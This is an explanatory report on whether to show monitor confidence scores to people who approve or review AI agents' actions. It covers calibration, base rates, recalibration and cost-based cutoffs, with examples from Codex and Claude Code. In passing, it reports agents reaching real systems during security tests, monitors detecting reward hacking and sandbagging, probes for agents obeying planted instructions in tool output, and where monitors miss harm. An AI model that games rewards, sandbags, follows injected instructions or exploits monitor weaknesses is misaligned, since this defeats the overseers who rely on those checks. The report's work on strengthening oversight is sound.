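# Showing monitor confidence scores to people who oversee AI agents

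## AI agents, monitors and the people who approve actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Companies that deploy agents often also run a monitor, an automated system that judges whether an agent's action or record of actions is harmful or unauthorised. Some monitors express that judgement as a number, called the monitor score. An overseer is a person who approves or blocks an agent's actions, or reviews them afterwards.

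Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are a familiar example. They edit files and run commands inside a developer's project. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work within a project's code. Some branches exist only on the developer's own machine, and others are on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and asks to run a command that deletes them. A monitor gives the command a score of 87 out of 100, where higher means more suspicious. The developer, who is the overseer here, sees the command and the score and must approve or block the command.

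The command comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which includes it among examples adapted from the company's incident log. The score of 87 is invented, but research monitors produce similar numbers. The monitor in *Back to Basics* (2026) scores an agent's work from 0 to 100, and its instructions describe the score as a probability of inappropriate behaviour.

The developer may have information that the monitor lacks. The command would destroy other people's work if "old branches" meant only the copies on the developer's machine, but it would do what everyone wanted if the team had agreed that morning to clear the server. The monitor may have detected that the pattern also matches a branch still in use, which a developer in a hurry could easily overlook.

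### Three uses of a score

Software can act on a monitor score automatically, blocking every command that scores above a set level and letting the rest run. It can also use the score to select cases, sending the overseer only the commands above that level. Or it can display the score for the overseer to weigh with the other information on the screen.

Automatic blocking depends only on whether a score of 87 is above or below the set level, so nobody has to interpret the number. Selection is much the same, except that the overseer knows from a case's arrival that the monitor found it suspicious. When the score is displayed, the overseer may take 87 to mean an 87% chance of harm. A score on a probability scale that nobody has shown to match how often harm occurs is a pseudo-probability, and an overseer can't distinguish it from a real probability by looking at it. The questions about human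 judgement therefore arise mainly with display, but blocking and selection still matter because they determine which cases reach a person at all.

One monitor can have more than one use. After several incidents in which its models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to monitor its testing environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a flag from this classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

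### Approval before the action: Auto-review and auto mode

Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but has no network access. It must request approval to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these requests go to the user by default, but the user can turn on Auto-review, which sends them to a separate reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript of the session and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It considers how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions.

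*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, people would have had to review the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

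Users of Auto-review see a risk level and perhaps a reason, but no numerical score is documented. According to OpenAI, each review in the Codex app appears with a status, such as Approved or Denied, and can include a risk level and an assessment of the user's authorisation. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), a post on an independent blog, lists the levels as low, medium, high and critical, and includes a written rationale in the same record. Another post on that blog, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), also lists a risk score, so the reviewer may at some point have produced a score that the app didn't display.

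After a denial, the main agent receives the rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask. OpenAI describes a menu of recent denials from which the user can approve one exact action for one retry. Auto-review also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Claude Code offers a similar choice. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The documented approval prompt contains a short description of the action, the command itself, a line saying that the command requires approval, and a list of ways to accept or refuse. It doesn't include a monitor score, so in this mode the developer with the branch-deleting command would see the command but not the score of 87.

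In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the person who approves actions. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Anthropic describes two stages for all other actions. A fast filter gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reviews whatever the filter flagged, using written reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

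The user sees little of this. *Auto Mode*, a third-party guide, says that a denial now triggers a notification and is added to a list, where the user can retry the command. Users previously got no notice of denials. Neither the guide nor Anthropic mentions a score in the notification.

Automatic review is becoming the norm. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It cited a 97% approval rate for manual prompts and a study of 1,053 paid testers in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

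People still make some of these decisions, and the ones left to them can be the difficult ones. Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service depends on. In most of the dangerous actions that auto mode let through and Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The developer in the branch example can settle the question of consent at once if they read the command.

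### Review after the action: offline monitoring

In offline monitoring, a monitor examines records of what agents have already done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how frontier AI companies use offline monitoring on their internal agents. Human reviewers examine the activity that monitors flag, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. They can no longer block the action, but they may be able to undo its effects or prevent it from happening again.

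Anthropic described its monitoring pipeline in an April 2026 alignment risk update. One monitor reads what agents write, including their reasoning. Another also reads the prompts, and flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. A second stage discards 95% of that monitor's flags as false positives, and a summarising tool picks out the most concerning of the rest. Across the pipeline, researchers review on the order of 50 records a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's later report, gives the same weekly figure.

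Anthropic says the researchers receive summaries. It does not mention a number beside them, so any score in the pipeline may be used only for selection. OpenAI's security team handles alerts about Codex in a similar way. An AI triage agent reads the logs of what the user requested and what Codex did, then passes its analysis to the team for review. OpenAI (2026) does not specify whether the analysis includes a score or a level.

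Outsiders know even less about how well the reviewers judge what they receive. In one small test, Anthropic inserted five staged attack records into a day's traffic, and the pipeline surfaced four. The test measured only the pipeline's selection, not human judgment. GovAI recommends that companies also publish the share of staged attacks that reviewers escalate after seeing them. While checking environments used to train its models, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. Ignoring a monitor when it is right, as these reviewers did, is called under-reliance. The opposite error, following a monitor when it is wrong, is called over-reliance. Anthropic did not describe what the reviewers saw when they dismissed the flags.

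According to their documentation, these products and pipelines show overseers levels, reasons, summaries or nothing. Showing the confidence score itself would be a small change to the software, but whether it would be a good one depends partly on how reliable the score is.

### How to describe a monitor's performance

If 100 of 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful, the base rate (the share of reviewed actions that are harmful) is 1%. This example assumes the monitor has the error rates Anthropic reported for the two stages of auto mode together, which missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

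| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 83 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 40 out of 9,900. The table is only an illustration, because the base rate is made up and Anthropic measured the two error rates on separate sets of actions. The 17% miss rate comes from just 52 real cases, so two more misses would have lowered the hit rate by about four points.

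A monitor's designers can reduce the number of dangerous actions it misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The fast first stage of auto mode, on its own, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the table would show about 840 false alarms instead of 40.

The overseer wants to know the chance that a flagged action is harmful, which depends on the base rate as well as these two rates. In the table, 83 of the 123 flagged actions are harmful, or about two in three. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would flag about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so only about one in six flagged actions would be harmful.

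Two further measures concern the scores themselves. The first, discrimination, is how well scores separate harmful from harmless actions, regardless of their absolute values. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that the best monitors reached 0.96 at detecting reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in a task's scoring, and 0.91 at detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught around 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

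A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a monitor gives 200 commands a score of 87 out of 100. If its scores are calibrated, about 174 of those commands will be harmful. If only 60 are harmful, then 87 was much too high as a probability, although the monitor may still be very good at ranking commands by how likely they are to be harmful.

A monitor can discriminate well without being calibrated, and vice versa. If a monitor gave every harmful command a score of 87 and every harmless command 80, it would discriminate perfectly, but an overseer who read the scores as probabilities would block nearly everything. A monitor that gave every command a score of 1, when 1% of commands are harmful, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful commands from harmless ones. The performance figures above from Anthropic and METR cover error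 rates and discrimination, so they don't show whether a command with a score of 87 has an 87% chance of being harmful.

That is workable for an engineer who sets up automatic blocking, because the engineer can choose the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms. The developer reviewing the branch-deleting command has only the command and a score of 87, with no record of how earlier actions with that score turned out. Seeing the score may or may not improve the developer's decision. It might prompt the developer to recheck a pattern that would delete a colleague's work, but it might also stop a deletion that the whole team wanted. A score of 12 on the same command might have led the developer to approve a harmful deletion too quickly.

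## When a monitor score is a probability

Whether a monitor score is a real probability of harm depends on calibration, which has an exact definition. Let S be the score divided by 100, and let Y be 1 if an action is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The scores are calibrated when, for every value s that the monitor gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

The left-hand side is the share of actions with score s that are harmful. A score on a probability scale is a pseudo-probability until someone shows that the equation holds, at least approximately, for the kind of actions under review. Such a score may be accurate, but the overseer has no grounds for relying on it.

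Calibration depends on the cases as well as the monitor. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats it as specific to a distribution of cases rather than a fixed property of the scoring system. A monitor whose scores matched the outcomes in a company's staged attacks may therefore give scores that can't be read as probabilities when the company uses it on real work.

### Where the number comes from

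The simplest way to get a score is to ask a language model to write one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which monitors read the opening steps of a plan and predict whether it will end in something unethical. It prompts them for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and suggests thinking of the score as "the probability that the trajectory contains something unethical". The prompt also calls for precise scores, "not just round numbers such as multiples of 5 or 10".

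An instruction can change which numbers a model writes, but it can't supply the information needed to estimate a probability. The prompt contains no base rate and no record of how earlier scores turned out. It also defines 50 as having no idea whether the agent did something suspicious, but a monitor with no information about a particular action should give the base rate, which might be 1% or lower.

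Language models asked for a confidence score tend to reuse a few round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of the scores it gave, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of the questions but answered only 79% of those correctly. The preference for round numbers persisted on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. Asking for unrounded scores may spread the numbers out, but a score of 73 would be based on no more evidence than a score of 75, even though a reader may assume otherwise.

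Software can also read a score from token probabilities. A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this method with models that had to choose between answers A and B. If l(A) and l(B) are the model's raw values for the two tokens, then

p(A) = e^l(A) / (e^l(A) + e^l(B)).

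The result is the probability that the model writes "A". If a monitor has an 87% chance of writing "harmful" about an action, the share of such actions that are harmful could still be higher or lower than 87%.

A third source of scores is a classifier trained on labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input instead of its text. Training pulls a classifier's scores towards the frequency of harm in its training data, which is usually far higher than in real work. PreAct-Bench, for instance, pairs each unethical plan with an ethical one, so a probe trained on those pairs starts from a 50% chance of harm.

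Finally, developers can run the monitor several times and count its verdicts. PreAct-Bench samples each model ten times and counts how often it predicts a malicious next step. This count measures how consistent the model is, so seven out of ten doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the next step is malicious. A monitor that fails to recognize some kind of harm can call a harmful action "harmless" all ten times.

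A middling score shown to an overseer may be a default value, entered because the software could not read the monitor's answer. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a suspicion scale from 1 to 10 and records a 5 whenever the software cannot extract a valid score. Afrin and Shihab likewise entered 0.5 for unreadable answers, which made up as much as 21% of one model's output.

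### Three meanings of 70

If the branch-deleting command gets a 70, the number could mean a 70% chance that the command is harmful. It could also mean that the command is certainly harmful, with a severity of 7 out of 10, or that the monitor is 70% confident in its verdict. If that verdict is "harmless", the implied chance of harm is 30%, so an overseer who reads 70 as the chance of harm would wrongly conclude that the monitor rated the command as probably harmful.

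Chance and severity are easy to confuse, even for researchers. PreAct-Bench describes its human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, as the likelihood that a plan leads to malicious acts, but its instructions asked raters for the extent of the unethical behaviour, from "minimally unethical" to "completely unethical and exploitative". The paper compares models' predictions with these ratings and describes repeated sampling as better than asking a model for a rating directly. However, its published figures show that the direct ratings were closer to the human ones for all seven models compared. One possible reason is that the direct ratings used the same scale as the human raters, while the sampled counts estimated a chance.

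Confidence in a verdict is another separate quantity. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 70 in words, as being "moderately confident" that one's answer is correct. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected both probabilities and overall confidence from models that forecast football matches. The probabilities of a win, draw or loss broadly matched the results. Overall confidence did not work as a probability, but it was informative. The most likely outcome came true in 50% of the forecasts with the lowest relative confidence and 73% of those with the highest.

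Even the word "calibrated" varies in meaning. *Back to Basics* prompts its monitor to be well calibrated, which it explains as being neither paranoid nor too moderate. A monitor could fit that description without its scores matching how often agents actually misbehave.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the cases into bins by score, for example 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and so on, and compares the average score in each bin with what happened. For a monitor,

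ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |h_b − s_b|,

where n_b is the number of actions in bin b, N is the total number, h_b is the share of the bin's actions that are harmful, and s_b is the bin's average score as a fraction. An ECE of 0 means that scores and outcomes match in every bin.

Suppose a monitor gives 900 actions a score of 5, and 2% of them are harmful. It gives another 100 actions a score of 87, and 30% of them are harmful. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.57 = 0.084, or about 8 points, but the score of 87 shown to the overseer is 57 points too high. When harm is rare, most actions get low scores, so the ECE mostly reflects the error on those actions.

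In the extreme case, a useless monitor gives every action the base rate as its score. If 0.1% of actions are harmful and the monitor always outputs 0.1%, all its scores fall in one bin and its ECE is exactly 0, although its AUROC is only 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), doesn't reveal the problem by itself either. The constant monitor's Brier score is about 0.001, very close to the ideal of 0, because 99.9% of the actions are harmless.

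In *HalluScan* (2026), the best-calibrated method for detecting false statements had an ECE of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.527. Its scores roughly matched the observed frequencies but hardly distinguished false statements from true ones.

### The same score at different base rates

Suppose a monitor gives a high score to 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Its developers test it on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless actions. It gives high scores to 4,000 of the harmful actions and 50 of the harmless ones, so 98.8% of the actions with high scores are harmful. The developers could reasonably label a high score "99% likely to be harmful".

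In use, one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and 80 of these get a high score. The monitor also gives a high score to 1% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is 999. Only 80 of the 1,079 high scores, or 7.4%, are for harmful actions. The monitor's error rates are the same as in the test, but the label is now wrong by more than 90 percentage points.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A high score is 80 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds of harm by 80. Even odds become 80 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 80 to 999. Developers who know the real base rate can correct the label this way if the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same in use.

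PreAct-Bench gives a milder example, in which 8% of cases are malicious and a detector is right on 90% of malicious cases and 90% of harmless ones. Only 44% of its flags are then correct. The 8% is the approximate share of user requests that are malicious, which the paper uses as a stand-in for the unknown rate at which models misbehave. At this base rate, none of the seven models in the paper's main comparison caught at least 75% of the unethical plans while getting at least 70% of its flags right. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical plans. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

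### Measured calibration

Much of the evidence comes from language models that judge answers, which is similar to a monitor's work. Tian and colleagues tested 14 such judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer. When the judges wrote down their confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 to 74 percentage points. GPT-4o was poorly calibrated however its confidence was measured, with an ECE of 39 points for written confidence, 47 for a vote over ten samples and 45 for token probabilities.

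Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors have improved unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied a situation closer to an overseer's. After a coding agent wrote a fix for a software problem, a reviewing agent built on the same model inspected the fix and estimated the chance that it worked. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a frontier model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems, then recorded which ones it resolved.

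| Model and task | Mean stated chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing a fix | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reviewing a fix | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reviewing a fix | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Frontier model, open problems | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

The model's estimates for the mathematical problems were much too high but still useful for ranking them. It resolved about 5% of the problems it gave a 50–59% chance of success, and three of the eight it gave an 80–89% chance. The reviewing agents' estimates were of little use even for ranking. All of these estimates were about success, so they don't show whether a monitor's scores for harm would be too high or too low.

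The wording of the request changed the results considerably. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good fixes as for bad ones, so its calibration improved but it became no better at telling them apart. A monitor's scores may also depend on the wording of its prompt.

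Guard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, are closer to monitors in purpose. The best calibrated one in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) had an average ECE of 0.0875. Two of the strongest classifiers in that comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores, and Qwen3Guard made more errors with confidence above 90%.

Few studies have directly measured the calibration of monitors that watch agents' actions. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, includes a risk scorer with a raw expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085, measured on 128 synthetic cases. That is a good result, but 128 cases are far too few to establish what a high score means when harm is rare.

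Calibrated scores for individual steps don't determine a calibrated score for a whole record of work. If each of two steps has a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that both are harmless is 81% if the steps are independent, but dependence can put it anywhere from 80% to 90%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and test agents on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

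### Turning scores into probabilities

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to convert raw scores into probabilities. The two standard methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve. In the version that *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes, the developers first collect past scores with their outcomes. They convert each score s, as a fraction, to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). They then find the two numbers a and b that make the known outcomes most likely under the formula

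p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × log-odds + b)).

From then on, the software applies the formula to each new score. If a is 1 and b is 0, the scores don't change. A negative b lowers every probability, and an a below 1 makes extreme scores less extreme.

Earlier, the example monitor gave 200 commands a score of 87, and only 60 of them, or 30%, were harmful. Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = −2.75. The log-odds of 0.87 are 1.90, so the formula turns a score of 87 into 30%. It turns 50 into 6% and 95 into 55%. A score of 100 has infinite log-odds, so developers must first replace it with a slightly lower score.

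Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The developers sort the known cases by score and use each case's outcome, 0 or 1, as its initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one after it, they pool the two and give both the average, repeating this until the estimates never fall as the score rises. Suppose five actions have scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The estimate drops from 1 to 0 between the actions at 40 and 60, so each gets 0.5. The final estimates are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

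The result gives an action with a score of 80 a 100% probability of being harmful, based on only two cases. This is overfitting, in which a method fits chance patterns in a small sample. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that isotonic regression is more flexible than methods with a fixed curve but more prone to overfitting on small sets. The difference appeared in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tested probes for correct medical statements. Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234. Even with Platt scaling, ECE remained above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration, in 15 of the 16 test conditions.

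Neither method makes a monitor better at finding harm. Afrin and Shihab prove that any conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the ECE of GPT's estimates to 0.01 with Platt scaling, but the AUROC was still 0.58. The corrected estimates matched how often fixes worked but barely distinguished the fixes that worked from those that didn't. Recalibrating a monitor also shifts its scores relative to any fixed blocking level, so the team has to set that level again.

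### Moving to new data

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task works on another. They ran 1,176 such transfers, using 13 language-model judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarising and writing code. The table shows results for the main set of 448. Temperature scaling is a simpler version of Platt scaling that fits only one number. A transfer counts as worse if the correction raised the Brier score on the new task.

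| Correction | Average ECE on the new task | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another task | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 cases from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |

Sixteen labelled cases from the target task helped more than a correction fitted on another task, although an ECE of 0.254 is still poor. The main judges were small models, but transferring corrections was no safer with stronger ones. With four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task made calibration worse in 55% of transfers, apparently because their raw scores needed less correction. Each task had only 40 items, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

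Labels from the new setting are also necessary in principle. Imagine two workplaces in which the agents' actions and the monitor's scores look identical, but a quarter of the actions are harmful in one and three-quarters are harmful in the other. Without known outcomes, any method must give the same probability in both, so it will be at least 25 points off in one of them. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to show that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

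One such assumption is that only the base rate has changed, as in the 7.4% example. *Available Guardrails* (2026) found that correcting for a known new base rate restored most of the lost accuracy in its tests, but the system then had to leave more than half of the cases undecided. When the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, only new labels helped. In Afrin and Shihab's transfers, a method that assumed only the base rate had changed made 49% of cases worse, which suggests that real changes of task seldom affect the base rate alone.

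Guard models show the same weakness. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was right. On new datasets, these models still ranked verdicts well, but even the best combination had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206. *UniGuard* (2026) had more encouraging results. It added a calibration objective to the training of a guard model, and a confidence threshold chosen on development data remained useful for kinds of input the model had not seen.

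A simple alarm can also fail when the setting changes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether probes on an agent's internal activity can predict if the agent will carry out planted instructions it has just read in a tool's output. Gao chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% or 10% of cases, then tested them on new cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, so it can be high even when a few harmless cases have the highest scores. For two other monitors, the 10% thresholds produced false alarms in 18.7% and 20% of cases.

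The test used one small model and counted ten attempts at each task as a single case, so it doesn't show that such probes generally fail. In two of Gao's other settings, monitors caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at the 5% threshold. The grouping of attempts also matters because the false-alarm rate for single actions is a poor guide to the rate for a whole session. If false alarms are independent, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per action will raise at least one in about 40% of harmless ten-action sessions.

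### Too few harmful cases

Recalibration requires known harmful cases, and successful agents produce few of them. If one in 1,000 actions is harmful, a company would have to establish the outcomes of 100,000 randomly chosen actions to find about 100 harmful ones, and those would be spread across the whole range of scores. Anthropic's test of auto mode had 52 real dangerous actions, an average of about five per ten-point band on a 0-to-100 score.

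Suppose 20 past actions scored between 85 and 90, and 6 of them were harmful. The best estimate of the chance that a new action in this band is harmful is 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Platt scaling reduces this uncertainty by fitting one curve to all the scores, but it assumes that the curve has the right shape. Automatic blocking also makes outcomes harder to collect, because nobody can observe whether a blocked action would have done harm, so somebody has to judge it instead.

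Developers can stage attacks to get more harmful cases, but the base rate is then artificial and the setting differs from real use. Platt scaling reduced NEXUS's expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013, but the 128 test cases were synthetic, and some of the 15 bins used to calculate the error contained very few cases.

Methods that use more information from each case can work with fewer cases. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a simple model to 48 features of an agent's entire run, such as how its token probabilities changed from step to step. On a set of very hard exam questions, this model had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. However, it predicted success and failure, which are both more common than harm, and its AUROC on the same questions was only 0.644.

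A company can also set an alarm threshold directly on the raw score, without converting it to a probability. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found this approach simple and effective. Limiting false alarms this way requires only harmless cases, which are plentiful. Gao calculates that 59 independent harmless cases are enough to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. In one of Gao's settings only 23 such cases were available, so the procedure set no threshold. The threshold limits false alarms only while new cases resemble the old ones. It doesn't guarantee that any given share of harmful actions will be caught, and it gives the developer with the branch-deleting command no estimate of the chance of harm.

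## How a score should enter the decision to approve

Even an accurate probability of harm isn't enough to decide whether to approve an action. The decision also depends on how bad it would be to approve a harmful action or reject a safe one. A 5% chance of harm may be acceptable if the worst outcome is losing a file that the developer can restore in a minute, but not if it is losing a customer database.

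### The cutoff

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Let H be the cost of harm, meaning how much worse it is to approve a harmful action than to block it. Let B be the cost of a needless block, meaning how much worse it is to block a harmless action than to approve it. Approving then has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. The overseer should block when

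p × H > (1 − p) × B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the cutoff, the probability of harm above which blocking is better than approving. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If harm is 9 times as bad as a needless block, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%.

The formula also applies outside AI. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers decisions in which different errors carry different penalties. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. A lender who knows the true probabilities should therefore reject anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad borrower. In a second example, about card fraud, the cost depends on the amount of each transaction.

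The consequences of a wrong decision also vary from case to case. Deleting a branch does little harm if a colleague has a copy, but it may destroy weeks of work if that branch is the only copy. No single cutoff suits both cases, even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated, and the developer may be able to tell which case applies more reliably than the monitor can.

### When a wrong number changes the decision

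The first two rows of the table use the earlier monitor, whose high scores were right only 7.4% of the time. They assume that it displays each of those scores as 87 and that the overseer reads this as 87%. The two rows differ in the cost of harm. In the third row, the displayed figure is too low. Expected costs are calculated from the true probability, in units of one needless block.

| Cost of harm | Cutoff | True chance | Displayed | Cost of approving | Cost of blocking | Right choice | Choice from the display |
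|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 7.4% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.93 | Approve | Block |
| 99 | 1% | 7.4% | 87% | 7.33 | 0.93 | Block | Block |
| 9 | 10% | 30% | 4% | 2.70 | 0.70 | Block | Approve |

A wrong number changes the decision only if it falls on the other side of the cutoff from the true probability. The expected loss from the wrong choice is then (B + H) times the distance between the true probability and the cutoff, regardless of how far off the displayed number is. In the first row, the display is about 80 points too high, but the expected loss is only 0.26 times the loss from a needless block. In the third row, the display is 26 points too low, and the expected loss is 2 times the loss from a needless block.

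### Moving the cutoff

An overseer can make good decisions with distorted scores if the distortion keeps them in the right order. Under the Platt correction worked out earlier, the chance of harm is just under 10% at a score of 63 and just over 10% at 64. An overseer with a 10% cutoff can therefore block every action that scores 64 or higher, without converting each score, and make the same decisions as with the true probabilities. With a 1% cutoff, the overseer should block every action that scores 14 or higher.

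Someone has to find those levels from cases with known outcomes. The scikit-learn tool finds the score cutoff that gives the lowest total cost on past data.

Moving the score cutoff doesn't work if the distortion differs between kinds of action. Suppose a score of 50 means a 6% chance of harm for commands that delete files but 25% for commands that send data outside the company. If the limit is a 10% chance of harm, the overseer should approve the deletion and block the transfer, but any single score cutoff would approve both or block both. A separate cutoff for each kind of action would work, but the team would need known outcomes for each kind, and harmful cases are already scarce.

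Often nobody knows how the scores are distorted. Rothblum and Yona, in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022), ask what cutoff to use when only an upper limit on a predictor's miscalibration is known. Lowering the cutoff helps if the predictor understates the risk but makes things worse if it overstates the risk.

Suppose harm is 9 times as bad as a needless block, and any displayed probability may be up to 15 points too high or too low. When the display shows 5%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Approving at 20% and blocking at 0% are equally bad, since each is worse than the right choice by the equivalent of one needless block on average. An overseer who wants to limit the worst case should therefore block when the display shows more than 5%, instead of the 10% that would apply if the displayed probabilities were exact. If harm is 99 times as bad as a needless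 block, the same reasoning leads the overseer to block everything, whatever the score.

### The argument for showing the score

An overseer can also decide without a score, from the command, the context and a rough idea of how often agents do harm. The argument that showing the score will improve those decisions has four premises:

1. The score carries information about harm that the overseer doesn't already have.
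2. The overseer reads the score as it is meant.
3. The overseer combines it correctly with the other evidence.
4. Seeing the score doesn't make the overseer check the action less carefully.

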